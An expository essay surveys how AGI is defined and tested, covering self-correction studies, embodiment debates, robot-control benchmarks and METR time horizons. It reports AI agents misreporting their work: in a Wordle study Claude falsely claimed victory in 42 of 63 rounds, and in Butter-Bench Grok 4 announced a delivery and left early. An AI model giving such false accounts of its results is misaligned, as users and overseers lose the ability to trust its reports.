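To compare the abilities a person and a model have in themselves, a tester should take the aids away from both. This is easy with people, since the tester can remove the paper and the phone, but with a model it's hard to know where to stop. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text already in view. Without the text it had just written, it couldn't finish a sentence. The tester therefore has to decide how much of its own thinking the model may keep.

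ARC Prize's standard harness let Astra write notes, which human testers couldn't do, but discarded its reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning, which is closer to how people took the test, though it may keep more detail than a person would remember.

If the question is instead what a system can do at work, it makes more sense to give the system and the people it is compared with the same tools and enough time to use them, as Burnell and colleagues' scheme at Google DeepMind requires. The choice of people then matters more, because a code interpreter is useless to someone who can't program. This approach also can't detect a contortion, because a candidate who knows the capital of Mongolia and one who looks it up give the same answer.

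Neither comparison is enough to answer both questions, so it makes sense to test people and systems with and without the tools and publish all the results. If a system's score drops sharply without its notes while a person's falls by a tenth, that difference is more informative about the system than either of its scores alone.

### Checking an answer without help

Self-correction raises a similar problem, because the help may come from outside. A programmer can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, but someone rereading their own essay has to find the mistakes alone. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model finds and corrects its mistakes without outside feedback. A model that can correct itself only with such feedback still depends on someone or something else to notice its errors.

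In 2023, language models were bad at checking their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise their answer and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5 to 89 per cent, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8 to 41.8 per cent.

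Earlier studies had found large improvements, but some had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7 per cent on the same common-sense questions. This is a big advantage in a multiple-choice test, because the model can rule out an option after each wrong answer and never revises a correct one. In another case, Huang and colleagues found that the request for a revision contained instructions missing from the original question. When they included those instructions in the original question, the first answers scored 81.8 per cent and the revised ones 75.1.

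*Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks* (Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2025), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, tested for the same weakness in ordinary games. A version of Claude that could operate a computer played 63 rounds of Wordle, in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. Claude solved 17 and recognised that it had lost four. In the other 42 it falsely claimed to have won. In one round it typed MASH without deleting WALK, leaving the invalid word WALKM on the board. It went on suggesting words that the game never registered, and finally announced that it had won with HAPPY.

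Claude recovered from some mistakes, such as clicking a button that didn't respond. OpenAI's o1, which got a picture of the board after each guess, solved 50 of the 63. In seven of its failures, it described the feedback as inconsistent but didn't check whether it had misread the colours.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. These models are old now, but the finding gave a reason to think that they partly had the ability to correct themselves and weren't using it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models, and that adding the single word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3 per cent. A harness could easily add that word every time. The word contains no information about the error,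 so it would be odd to credit it with the correction, but without it the model often wouldn't have checked its output.

### When a second look helps

Results from 2026 are more mixed than those from 2023, and a simple formula explains some of the variation. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counts both the wrong answers that a second attempt repairs and the right ones it spoils. If $A$ is the model's accuracy at first, $R$ the share of wrong answers it repairs and $H$ the share of right answers it spoils, its accuracy changes by

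$$\Delta = (1-A)\,R - A\,H.$$

Suppose a model revises its answers, correcting 40 per cent of the wrong ones and spoiling 5 per cent of the right ones. If it starts at 50 per cent accuracy, it gains 17.5 percentage points. If it starts at 95 per cent, it loses 2.75, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. It breaks even at about 89 per cent. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy by revising, even if it corrects a much larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones.

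Zhang tested how well 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, revised their own answers without outside feedback. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on school mathematics. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score from 17.4 to 43 per cent, although the model changed about a fifth of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

Models correct themselves better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles in which the solver makes a long formula true by deciding which of its parts are true and which are false. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Across five models, revision removed about 66 per cent of the errors on average, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97 to 100 per cent.

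Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, has no such check. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns and scored slightly worse. But the other four models improved at least a little, so Stav and colleagues treat the drop as a problem with one model at one task. Neither they nor Zhang tested the newest systems.

When the feedback is exact, the best models hardly ever fail at simple revisions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (*Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, 2026) gave 19 models up to eight chances to revise a text until it met rules such as an exact word count. After each attempt, a program listed everything that was still wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 99 per cent, but the smallest model succeeded only 17.4 per cent of the time. In failed runs, the model often returned to a draft it had already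 tried. So even with a complete list of its errors, a model needs some ability to fix them. The test doesn't measure whether a model can notice its own errors, because the program found them.

### Mistakes that have already done damage

A system can correct a test answer without penalty. At work, it may have to undo an action, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the computer may have displayed a success message after the mistake.

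In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 such errors from AI agents' own attempts at tasks. They restored each situation to just after the mistake and had other models take over. In some runs the new model got no help. In others it was told that there had been an error, which action was wrong, or how to fix it. A recovery counted as complete only if the model corrected the error without damaging anything else, finished the task and, if there was a customer, told them what had happened.

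The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16 per cent of cases without help and in 27 per cent with a repair plan. Telling it that there was an error, or even where the error was, made almost no difference to that rate.

Those percentages make the models look worse than they are. Fifteen of the errors were impossible to correct, and for another 57 Dokme and colleagues didn't know whether a correction existed. In the two sets of tasks that every model attempted, the best model completed 54 per cent of recoveries with a plan on errors with a known fix. Most runs also began with another model's mistake, so they don't measure self-correction in the strict sense. The study had no human baseline, and a call-centre worker who takes over a colleague's half-finished case might also miss the wrong phone line.

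On tasks that used everyday apps, 84 runs passed the original test of success, so any definition that counts finished tasks would have counted them all as successes. But the error was still there in 40 of them, and in some of these a customer would have paid twice.

### Why some definitions require metacognition

Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must be able to monitor its own thinking (metacognition). Both of Google DeepMind's schemes include this ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues don't score it separately. Perez-Cruz and Shin say that any model meant to reach AGI must have "mechanisms for self-assessment, self-criticism, and autocorrection", because no system is likely to perform perfectly.

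Suppose two equally accurate systems each process 1,000 invoices and get 100 wrong. If the first marks those 100 as doubtful, it saves a clerk much of the work, because the clerk can check them and trust the rest. If the second is equally confident about all of its answers, the clerk has to check all 1,000 invoices or accept 100 errors. A general system needs to recognise when it is likely to be wrong even more than a narrow one does, because people will give it jobs that nobody tested it on.

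One objection to requiring self-criticism is that an intelligent enough system would develop it anyway. Perez-Cruz and Shin call this circular, and think that developers may have to train the ability explicitly. Even if the objection is right, testing for self-criticism would do no harm, since every AGI would pass.

They also consider a group of specialised programs with a gatekeeper that assigns each task to one of them. None of the specialists would need to know its own limits, but the gatekeeper would have to evaluate their work and its own choices, so the group would still need something like metacognition.

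A separate program could also do the checking. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied four fairly small open models and concluded that they fail to correct their reasoning mainly because they fail to monitor it. When the researchers inserted expressions of uncertainty, the models turned away from mistaken lines of reasoning. The paper therefore proposes using an outside monitor to detect errors. That would solve only part of the problem, because the models repaired fewer than 40 per cent of errors even when they had the locations of the errors.

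Under DeepMind's first principle, only what a system can do counts, so a model and its monitor could qualify as AGI together even if the model couldn't alone. Testers would then have to try the pair on unfamiliar work, because a monitor that reliably catches arithmetic errors may miss that a customer has paid twice.

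## Can an intelligence that does no physical work be called general?

Most definitions of AGI would accept a system that does no physical work, as long as it does well enough on tasks done at a screen. Critics object for several reasons, and an answer to one objection often does not address the others. Some say that physical work is too large a part of what people do to leave out. Others suspect that tests at a screen favour tasks that are easy for machines. Some roboticists and cognitive scientists have also argued that thinking depends on having a body.

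### Coffee, cooking and paid work

The coffee test began when Wozniak predicted in an interview that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a report on a workshop at the University of Tennessee, turned his remark into a procedure. The robot starts at the front door of someone unconnected with its makers. It must knock, explain itself and wait to be invited in. It must then find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The test's author guesses that a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

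Making coffee suits the purpose because anyone who only wanted coffee would find it much cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot. A robot that can use any kitchen makes economic sense only if it can learn other chores too. This argument about cost is reasonable, but a company that wanted publicity might still build a robot for this test alone.

In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The others were to follow a film, follow a novel, write a long program without bugs, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Marcus thought a domestic robot would need far more intelligence than a self-driving car, because roads are built to much the same pattern while every home is different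 and has its own dangers. But Musk would have won if a single system managed any three of the five, so he could have won with a system that could not cook.

The share of jobs that can be done from home gives a rough idea of how much work a screen-based definition covers. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) used surveys of American workers to estimate that at most 37 per cent of US jobs can be done entirely from home. Those jobs paid 46 per cent of all US wages. The share was 76 per cent in finance and insurance and 4 per cent in hotels and restaurants. It was lower in poorer countries, with under 25 per cent in Mexico and Turkey compared with over 40 per cent in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

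These figures are only a rough guide to how much work is physical. Dingel and Neiman ruled out jobs in which people work outdoors every day or handle objects a lot, but also jobs that involve dealing directly with the public or with violent people. Under their method, travel agents therefore count as unable to work from home and nursery teachers as able to. When they judged each occupation by hand, the estimate fell to 32 per cent of jobs and 42 per cent of wages.

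By this estimate, if wages measure value, a system that outperformed everyone in every job that people can do from home would fall short of OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work", because those jobs account for slightly less than half of all wages. Counting desk work within other jobs, such as a nurse's record-keeping, might raise the total above half. Whether such a system counts as an AGI could therefore depend on whether physical work is included in the total. Wages also leave out unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare, most of which is physical.

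Morris and colleagues accept that physical skill would make a system more general, but they don't require it. This works if generality is a matter of degree. A system that can do all desk work is more general than a chess program and less general than a system that can also cook. But then "general" has to mean "general at cognitive tasks", and an announcement of AGI without that qualification could badly mislead a cook or a builder. Some definitions are stricter, including one used in a forecasting question on the website Metaculus, which requires a robot.

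In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, don't accept this compromise, because they consider it inconsistent to call a system general if the definition excludes physical tasks such as walking. But they don't think people are general either. People can't navigate by echoes as bats do, and even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen plays badly compared with a computer. Adding physical tasks to a definition therefore wouldn't meet their standard for "general", and they would rather measure how quickly a system learns important tasks. The word is ordinarily used less strictly, since a general hospital doesn't have to treat every illness to be called one.

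### Why laundry is harder than chess

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make a computer match an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this difference, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Our ancestors have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made people so good at both that they don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people find it hard and assume that it is hard in itself.

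If Moravec was right, tests at a screen could seriously overstate how close machines are to people. Suppose that half of all human tasks are physical, and that a system can do 90 per cent of the screen-based tasks but only 10 per cent of the physical ones. A tester who uses only a screen would report 90 per cent, while the figure for all tasks is 50. The higher figure is accurate for screen-based tasks, but it leaves out roughly the tasks where machines start to fail. Mitchell told Scientific American that physical tasks dropped out of the definition once machines were clearly struggling with them, which adds to the suspicion that screen-based tests overstate what machines can do.

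Hendrycks and colleagues defend the boundary by saying that their subject is the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". An actuator is a part that produces movement, such as a motor. It would be odd to call a system less intelligent because it had a weak gripper, but weak grippers are only a small part of what Moravec described. A skilled person operating a robot arm by remote control can often get it to do jobs that it can't do under its own software. The motors are the same in both cases, and the person adds perception, judgement and control of movement, all of which come from the brain. The defence therefore works against a demand for good hardware, but not against the complaint that the tests leave out much of what is easy for brains and hard for machines.

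### The bodily abilities missing from the battery

Hendrycks and colleagues based their battery on CHC theory, a model of human abilities. The version of the theory that Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew published in 2018 lists several bodily abilities alongside reasoning and memory, but the battery omits nearly all the bodily ones.

| Ability in CHC theory | What it covers in people | Nearest equivalent in the AGI battery |
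|---|---|---|
| Psychomotor ability | strength, balance, coordination of the limbs, dexterity, steadiness, aim | none |
| Psychomotor speed | how fast someone moves their limbs, writes by hand or pronounces words | speed of producing text; speed and accuracy with a virtual pointer |
| Touch | telling things apart by feel | none |
| Kinaesthetic ability | sensing the position and movement of one's own body | none |
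| Smell | detecting and remembering odours | none |

This omission has a precedent in ordinary intelligence tests for adults, which don't usually include balancing or identifying smells. Psychologists have much less evidence about touch and smell as mental abilities than about vocabulary or memory. People also don't conclude that someone is unintelligent because they score badly on a test of balance.

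What remains is mostly knowledge of how physical things behave. A tester might ask what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, whether the events in a video clip are physically possible, or which path a zip should follow to close the suitcase in a picture. They might also ask whether the fridge is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. In 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for common sense, which includes the glass bottle question, but none for visual reasoning, which includes the suitcase question.

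The only real test of movement is to draw as many circles as possible with a computer mouse in 20 seconds, and GPT-5 scored zero on that too. Using a mouse requires control of movement, as threading a needle does, and the main difference is that the mouse's result appears on a screen. So in practice the battery separates what people do at a computer from what they do elsewhere, which isn't quite the same as separating the mind from its actuators. Hendrycks and colleagues use another term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

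### Whether thinking needs a body

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that AI research was wrong to start with reasoning instead of perception and movement. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could get around and survive in a changing world than to get from those animals to language and logic. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and perceive. He therefore built small robots controlled by layers of simple behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, with no central description of the world.

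Brooks also complained that AI researchers did the hardest part of the work for their programs. A researcher who tells a program that people can sit on chairs has already picked out the relevant fact from a room full of shadows and clutter. The same complaint could apply to language models, since the people who wrote their training text already decided what was worth describing.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks how words could mean anything to a machine. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters that the learner doesn't understand. Harnad proposes that some words have to be connected directly to things through the senses, and that other words can then be defined using them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes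 can learn what a zebra is by being told that it looks like a horse with stripes.

He also proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person both in what it writes and in how it deals with objects and people. He suspected that a machine would need those other abilities even to pass the written test, because people draw on them when they write.

In *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan describes thinking as an inner rehearsal of action that reuses what the brain already has for perceiving and moving. An animal that can try out an action in its imagination will often do better than one that can only act and see what happens. Morris and colleagues cite the book when they grant that a system might need a body to learn enough about the world to do some cognitive tasks.

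Saying that a definition of AGI is about the mind doesn't answer these arguments, because it assumes the mind could be the same without the body. A more serious reply is based on people with severe paralysis. Stephen Hawking did theoretical physics for decades while he could hardly move, so general intelligence can't require the ability to make coffee. However, Hawking had an ordinary childhood and became ill as an adult, so Brooks or Shanahan could say that his mind formed with the help of a working body. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, are a better test. Some never crawl or walk, yet they generally have normal intelligence.

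Even these children can see, hear and feel, and they can get other people to move things for them. Their development counts strongly against the idea that a mind needs normal movement, but it doesn't show that a mind could form without any senses or any influence on its surroundings. The example of paralysed people doesn't answer Moravec's objection either. A paralysed adult could watch a robot's camera feed and tell it how to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a system that has passed only written exams might not be able to do.

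A definition based on what a system can do could test physical understanding without requiring a robot. If some mental tasks require knowledge that only a body can supply, a system without one will fail them. Many of these tasks can be set on a screen, so the examiner only needs to include enough of them. This would answer Shanahan's concern and Harnad's suspicion about the written test, but not the claim that a machine's words mean nothing to it however well it uses them, because no score could settle that.

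### Passing the butter

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models understood enough to run a robot around a home or office. They used a simple robot with wheels, a camera and a laser for mapping its surroundings, but no arms, so that dexterity would hardly matter. The model chose commands such as driving a certain distance, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map or messaging someone, and ordinary software carried them out.

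The job was to fetch butter for someone, which included finding the delivered packages, working out which bag probably held the butter, and waiting until the person had taken it. Each model tried the whole job and five separate parts of it, five times each. For comparison, three people controlled the same robot from a web page without knowing the building or the tasks in advance.

The people completed 95 per cent of their attempts on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 37 and GPT-5 at 30. In one part, the person who wanted the butter had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. The people succeeded at this every time, but none of the models ever did. The models were also bad at waiting. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later. People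 made a similar mistake in a third of their attempts at that part.

Each model had only 30 attempts, and developers have since replaced all of these models. But the robot's actuators are unlikely to explain the models' results, because people controlling the same robot from a computer did much better. If AGI means being able to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, driving a robot through a web page should count, and so should flying a drone. A screen-based definition, applied consistently, would therefore include a good deal of physical work.

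Computing problems can also stop a model before it moves a robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy describe an experiment at Anthropic in August 2025, in which Claude Opus 4.1 helped employees with no expertise in robotics to operate a robot dog. These employees did substantially better than a team without Claude. But the model couldn't do the tasks on its own, and it got stuck working out how to connect to the robot.

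### From single joints to whole tasks

How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how much of the work other software does. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) varied that share for several robot bodies, most of them simulated. In one set of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, each model directed every movement of a robot arm's gripper using camera images and force-sensor readings. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5 per cent of the tasks, and many others completed none.

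Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models could make fewer than one, so the simulator paused while they computed each one. Even with the pauses, no model got a humanoid robot up off the floor.

The models did much better at manipulation when they supervised a robot policy, a separate network already trained to turn images and instructions into arm movements. But the two together still did worse than the policy alone. Older models overruled the policy so badly that they lost most of its benefit, while the best recent ones lost much less. The strongest language models did help on tasks that the policy couldn't do by itself.

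*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. The models used camera images to choose where the robot's grippers should go, and a shared harness calculated the joint movements. Scores include partial credit for the steps of a task. The table compares these models with the two leading robot policies.

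| System | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (robot policy) | 89.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 77.5% |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (robot policy) | 89.1% | 74.4% | 64.4% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6% | 82.5% | 46.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4% | 78.3% | 45.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5% | 77.7% | 40.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 69.4% | 38.8% | 66.9% |

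The overall score also includes a test of how well each system performs under changed conditions, such as poor lighting or dropped camera frames. When the images got worse, Sol's score fell by 77 percentage points and Opus 5.5's by 20.

The language models' manipulation scores varied a lot by task. Astra scored 86 per cent for opening a door, a standard example of something robots can't do, but 7 per cent for cleaning a desktop. All four models scored zero for stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim. Huang and colleagues attribute most manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to handle particular objects. In a separate case study, explicit advice on how to hold a pot improved the robot's grip, so at least some of what the models lacked was knowledge that can be put into words.

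A different harness can change a model's results considerably. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), Astra completed 83.3 per cent of the tasks in the RoboLab-120 benchmark, more than any robot policy in the comparison. With another group's harness, it completed about 57 per cent. The better harness gave the model more freedom to use its own abilities and had fewer hand-written rules about robots. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which covered 12 manipulation benchmarks, leading models could identify the right objects and recover from some failed movements without any training on the tasks. Their main physical weaknesses were grasping and aligning objects.

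Other robot-control tests are still far too hard for leading models. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that three of them completed none of the 25 test tasks in RoboWorld, which are meant to resemble real physical work. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, made no measurable progress on 16 of the tasks. On an easier set, at least one model succeeded at 44 per cent of the tasks. Success rates were lower for robots with more independently moving parts, so results from a single arm may be a poor guide to performance with a humanoid. Scores of 83 per cent and zero within about a month of each other show that "can control a robot" is as vague as "can do most cognitive tasks".

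A model may fail because it misjudges where things are or because it can't control the robot, and it would help to know which. The *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which covers 47 robots of nine types, separates what an agent can do with full access to the simulator's data from what it can do with the robot's sensors alone. A model that succeeds only with full access probably has trouble with perception.

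### In someone else's kitchen

Part of the difficulty of the coffee test is that the robot has never seen the house. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robot policy π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. The robot had wheels and two arms, and its jobs included putting dishes in a sink. The policy had learned partly from robots working in about 100 other homes. With data from that many homes, it did roughly as well in unfamiliar settings as a version that had trained in those settings. The company acknowledged that the policy still made many mistakes.

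This partly answers Marcus's point that every home is different, since experience of enough homes evidently helps with the next one. But the policy had practised the same kinds of chores elsewhere, whereas a robot taking the coffee test might have to use a machine it had never seen and ask the householder how to work it.

Epoch AI warns that such results are rare. Most demonstrations use robots given extra training for particular tasks in particular places, so they are not evidence that the robots can cope elsewhere. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people. Epoch AI considers this a smaller problem, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and a household may not mind if a chore takes all afternoon.

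### Borrowed experience

If understanding the physical world requires a body, models without one should do badly at physical reasoning even when they don't have to move anything. There was some evidence of this in 2025, when most models did no better than guessing on IntPhys 2, a test by Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta. The test shows videos in which objects behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen. People were almost always right. Brooks might have predicted this result, but the models tested are now out of date.

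The RoboColiseum results are harder to reconcile with his view. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model, scored 82.5 per cent on spatial reasoning, while the better of the two leading robot policies scored 74.4. If spatial understanding came from training with a body, the robot policies should have done better than the language models. The two policies were furthest ahead in handling objects, where they beat the best language model by about 18 and 19 percentage points. One of them, Paimon, also coped with changed conditions better than any language model did. Systems can apparently understand where things are without being good at picking them up, and vice versa.

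Sharrock and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Google had given a version of Gemini extra training in reasoning about robots and their surroundings, but it completed 27 per cent of the Butter-Bench attempts, while the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40 per cent. The difference is only four attempts out of 30, and the robotics version may have started from a smaller model. Still, the result suggests that the models' poor results weren't due to a lack of this kind of training.

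These results count against the idea that every intelligent system needs a body of its own. They don't show that bodies are irrelevant, because language models learn from text and pictures made by people with bodies. A model can know that a glass bottle breaks on concrete because many people have dropped bottles and written about it. Harnad could also point out that current models train on images as well as words, which gives them some of the connection he asked for between symbols and things. Developers don't usually publish everything they train their models on, so a supposedly bodiless model may have learned from recordings of robots.

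A fairer test would compare two models that differed only in whether their training included controlling a robot, real or simulated. The robot-trained model would presumably be better at stacking bowls, but that wouldn't prove much. If it was also better at following a story about a family moving a piano up a narrow staircase, that would be good evidence that a body helps with thinking.

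## What else does performance at a screen fail to show?

A bookkeeper can do the whole job on a computer. Even so, a test made up of bookkeeping tasks may not show an employer whether a system gets the accounts right often enough to work unsupervised, or whether it will know the business better after six months on the job.

### Succeeding half the time

METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. When models complete a task, they usually do so much faster than a person would, so the time horizon is not the time a model can work on its own, though people often misread it that way.

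As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the model try each task several times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80 per cent chance of success, $(t/h)^\beta$ has to equal 1/4, so the 80 per cent horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

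METR (2026) put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes on version 1.1 of its tasks. The model's 80 per cent horizon on the same tasks was about 1 hour 10 minutes. (This is calculated from METR's noise-adjusted estimate of 1 hour 16 minutes, which was 9 per cent higher than the unadjusted one.) So an employer who can accept one failure in five, but not one in two, would have to give the model tasks about a tenth as long.

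If we extend the curve, the model's 99 per cent horizon would be about 20 seconds. That figure is unreliable, because the curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, so the gap between them shrank from tenfold to less than fivefold. A model that did better on short tasks and equally well on the rest would therefore have had a lower headline figure.

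A model's reliability can also vary widely among tasks whose length is close to its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely hand over a good deal of work if they knew in advance which tasks the model always gets right, but the average doesn't identify those tasks.

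The longest horizons are the least certain. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, so once a model can do most of the long ones, few tasks remain that could show where it starts to fail.

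A better test at a screen could measure reliability, but it would be hard to build. METR (2026) says that some tasks aren't worth automating unless the system succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. To measure a 99 per cent horizon, testers would need about 300 very varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty. If 2 per cent were impossible because of a mistake in the marking, even a perfect system would score 98 per cent, and its 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero.

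Testers would also have to repeat this for different kinds of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and no need to know a company's history. Models did worse on the messier tasks in the set.

### Keeping what it has learned

New bookkeepers make mistakes too, but they usually make fewer as they get to know the business. Most language models don't improve with experience this way. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and developers normally leave them unchanged while people use it. A model can learn things during a conversation only because the conversation is part of its context, the text it is processing.

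Suppose a user tells a model on Monday that a client wants invoices in euros. The model can follow that instruction for the rest of the session. In a new session on Tuesday, it won't have that instruction unless its harness has saved a note and puts it back into the context. People, by contrast, retain new knowledge and skills over time without having to look them up, which researchers call continual learning.

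Notes work well for facts like the client's currency, but less well for skills that people can't fully put into words, such as an editor's feel for a magazine's style, which comes from hundreds of small corrections. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery when tested without notes, but notes may not be enough to fix the problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a place to record what they learned about a complex board game. None of the three had improved after 30 attempts. They may have drawn the wrong lessons from their games, which a better memory would not have corrected.

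Some researchers claim that their systems retain knowledge by changing their own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model rewrite a new passage as study material and train on it. The model then answered 47 per cent of questions about such passages correctly without seeing the passages again, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passages alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, is one reason developers leave the weights unchanged.

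Google researchers announced another approach, called Hope, in November 2025. Parts of the system update at different speeds, so some hold recent information and others change slowly. The announced results were mostly for ordinary language tasks and finding facts in long texts. Success at those tasks doesn't show that a system could learn a job over several months.

A screen-based test can measure continual learning. A tester could teach a system a job for a month and then examine it in a fresh session with its notes removed, though testing a month's learning this way takes a month. If the system passed, the results would also go out of date, because a system that keeps learning may be better or worse a year later, and two copies that work for different companies will no longer be the same system. A claim that such a system was an AGI would therefore apply only to the version tested.

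### How much reading it took

Musser reports a related complaint from Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, an early AGI researcher. Bach says a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest question. He expects it would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better.

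Testers can already measure the computing power that a system uses to answer, or at least what it costs, as ARC Prize does, but they can't tell from a score how much text the system was trained on. Two systems could give the same answer to every question even if one had been trained on a thousand times as much text as the other. To find out, testers would need the developer's records.

Researchers can instead limit the training text in advance. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), on the order of 100,000 times as much. Such a competition compares training methods, but it can't show how efficiently a finished commercial model learned.

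The comparison also unfairly favors people, because children learn from what they see and touch as well as from words, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. Bach's standard would exclude even people, since it requires a system to be more compact than a person and to have read less. It describes an ideal form of intelligence, whereas most definitions of AGI require only roughly the breadth of human ability, which a system could have however inefficiently it learned.

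His complaint matters more if the wastefulness continues after training. A system that needs thousands of examples to learn anything will struggle with the procedures of a small firm, which don't provide that many. A test at a screen would reveal this weakness if it included subjects about which little has been written.

### Work that no program can mark

Every task in METR's suite has a clear goal, and software can mark the result. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research, where much of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made them public. Each group gave an agent the main question from its paper, and one of the paper's authors graded the agent's attempt as a conference reviewer would.

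One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and money for extra computing.

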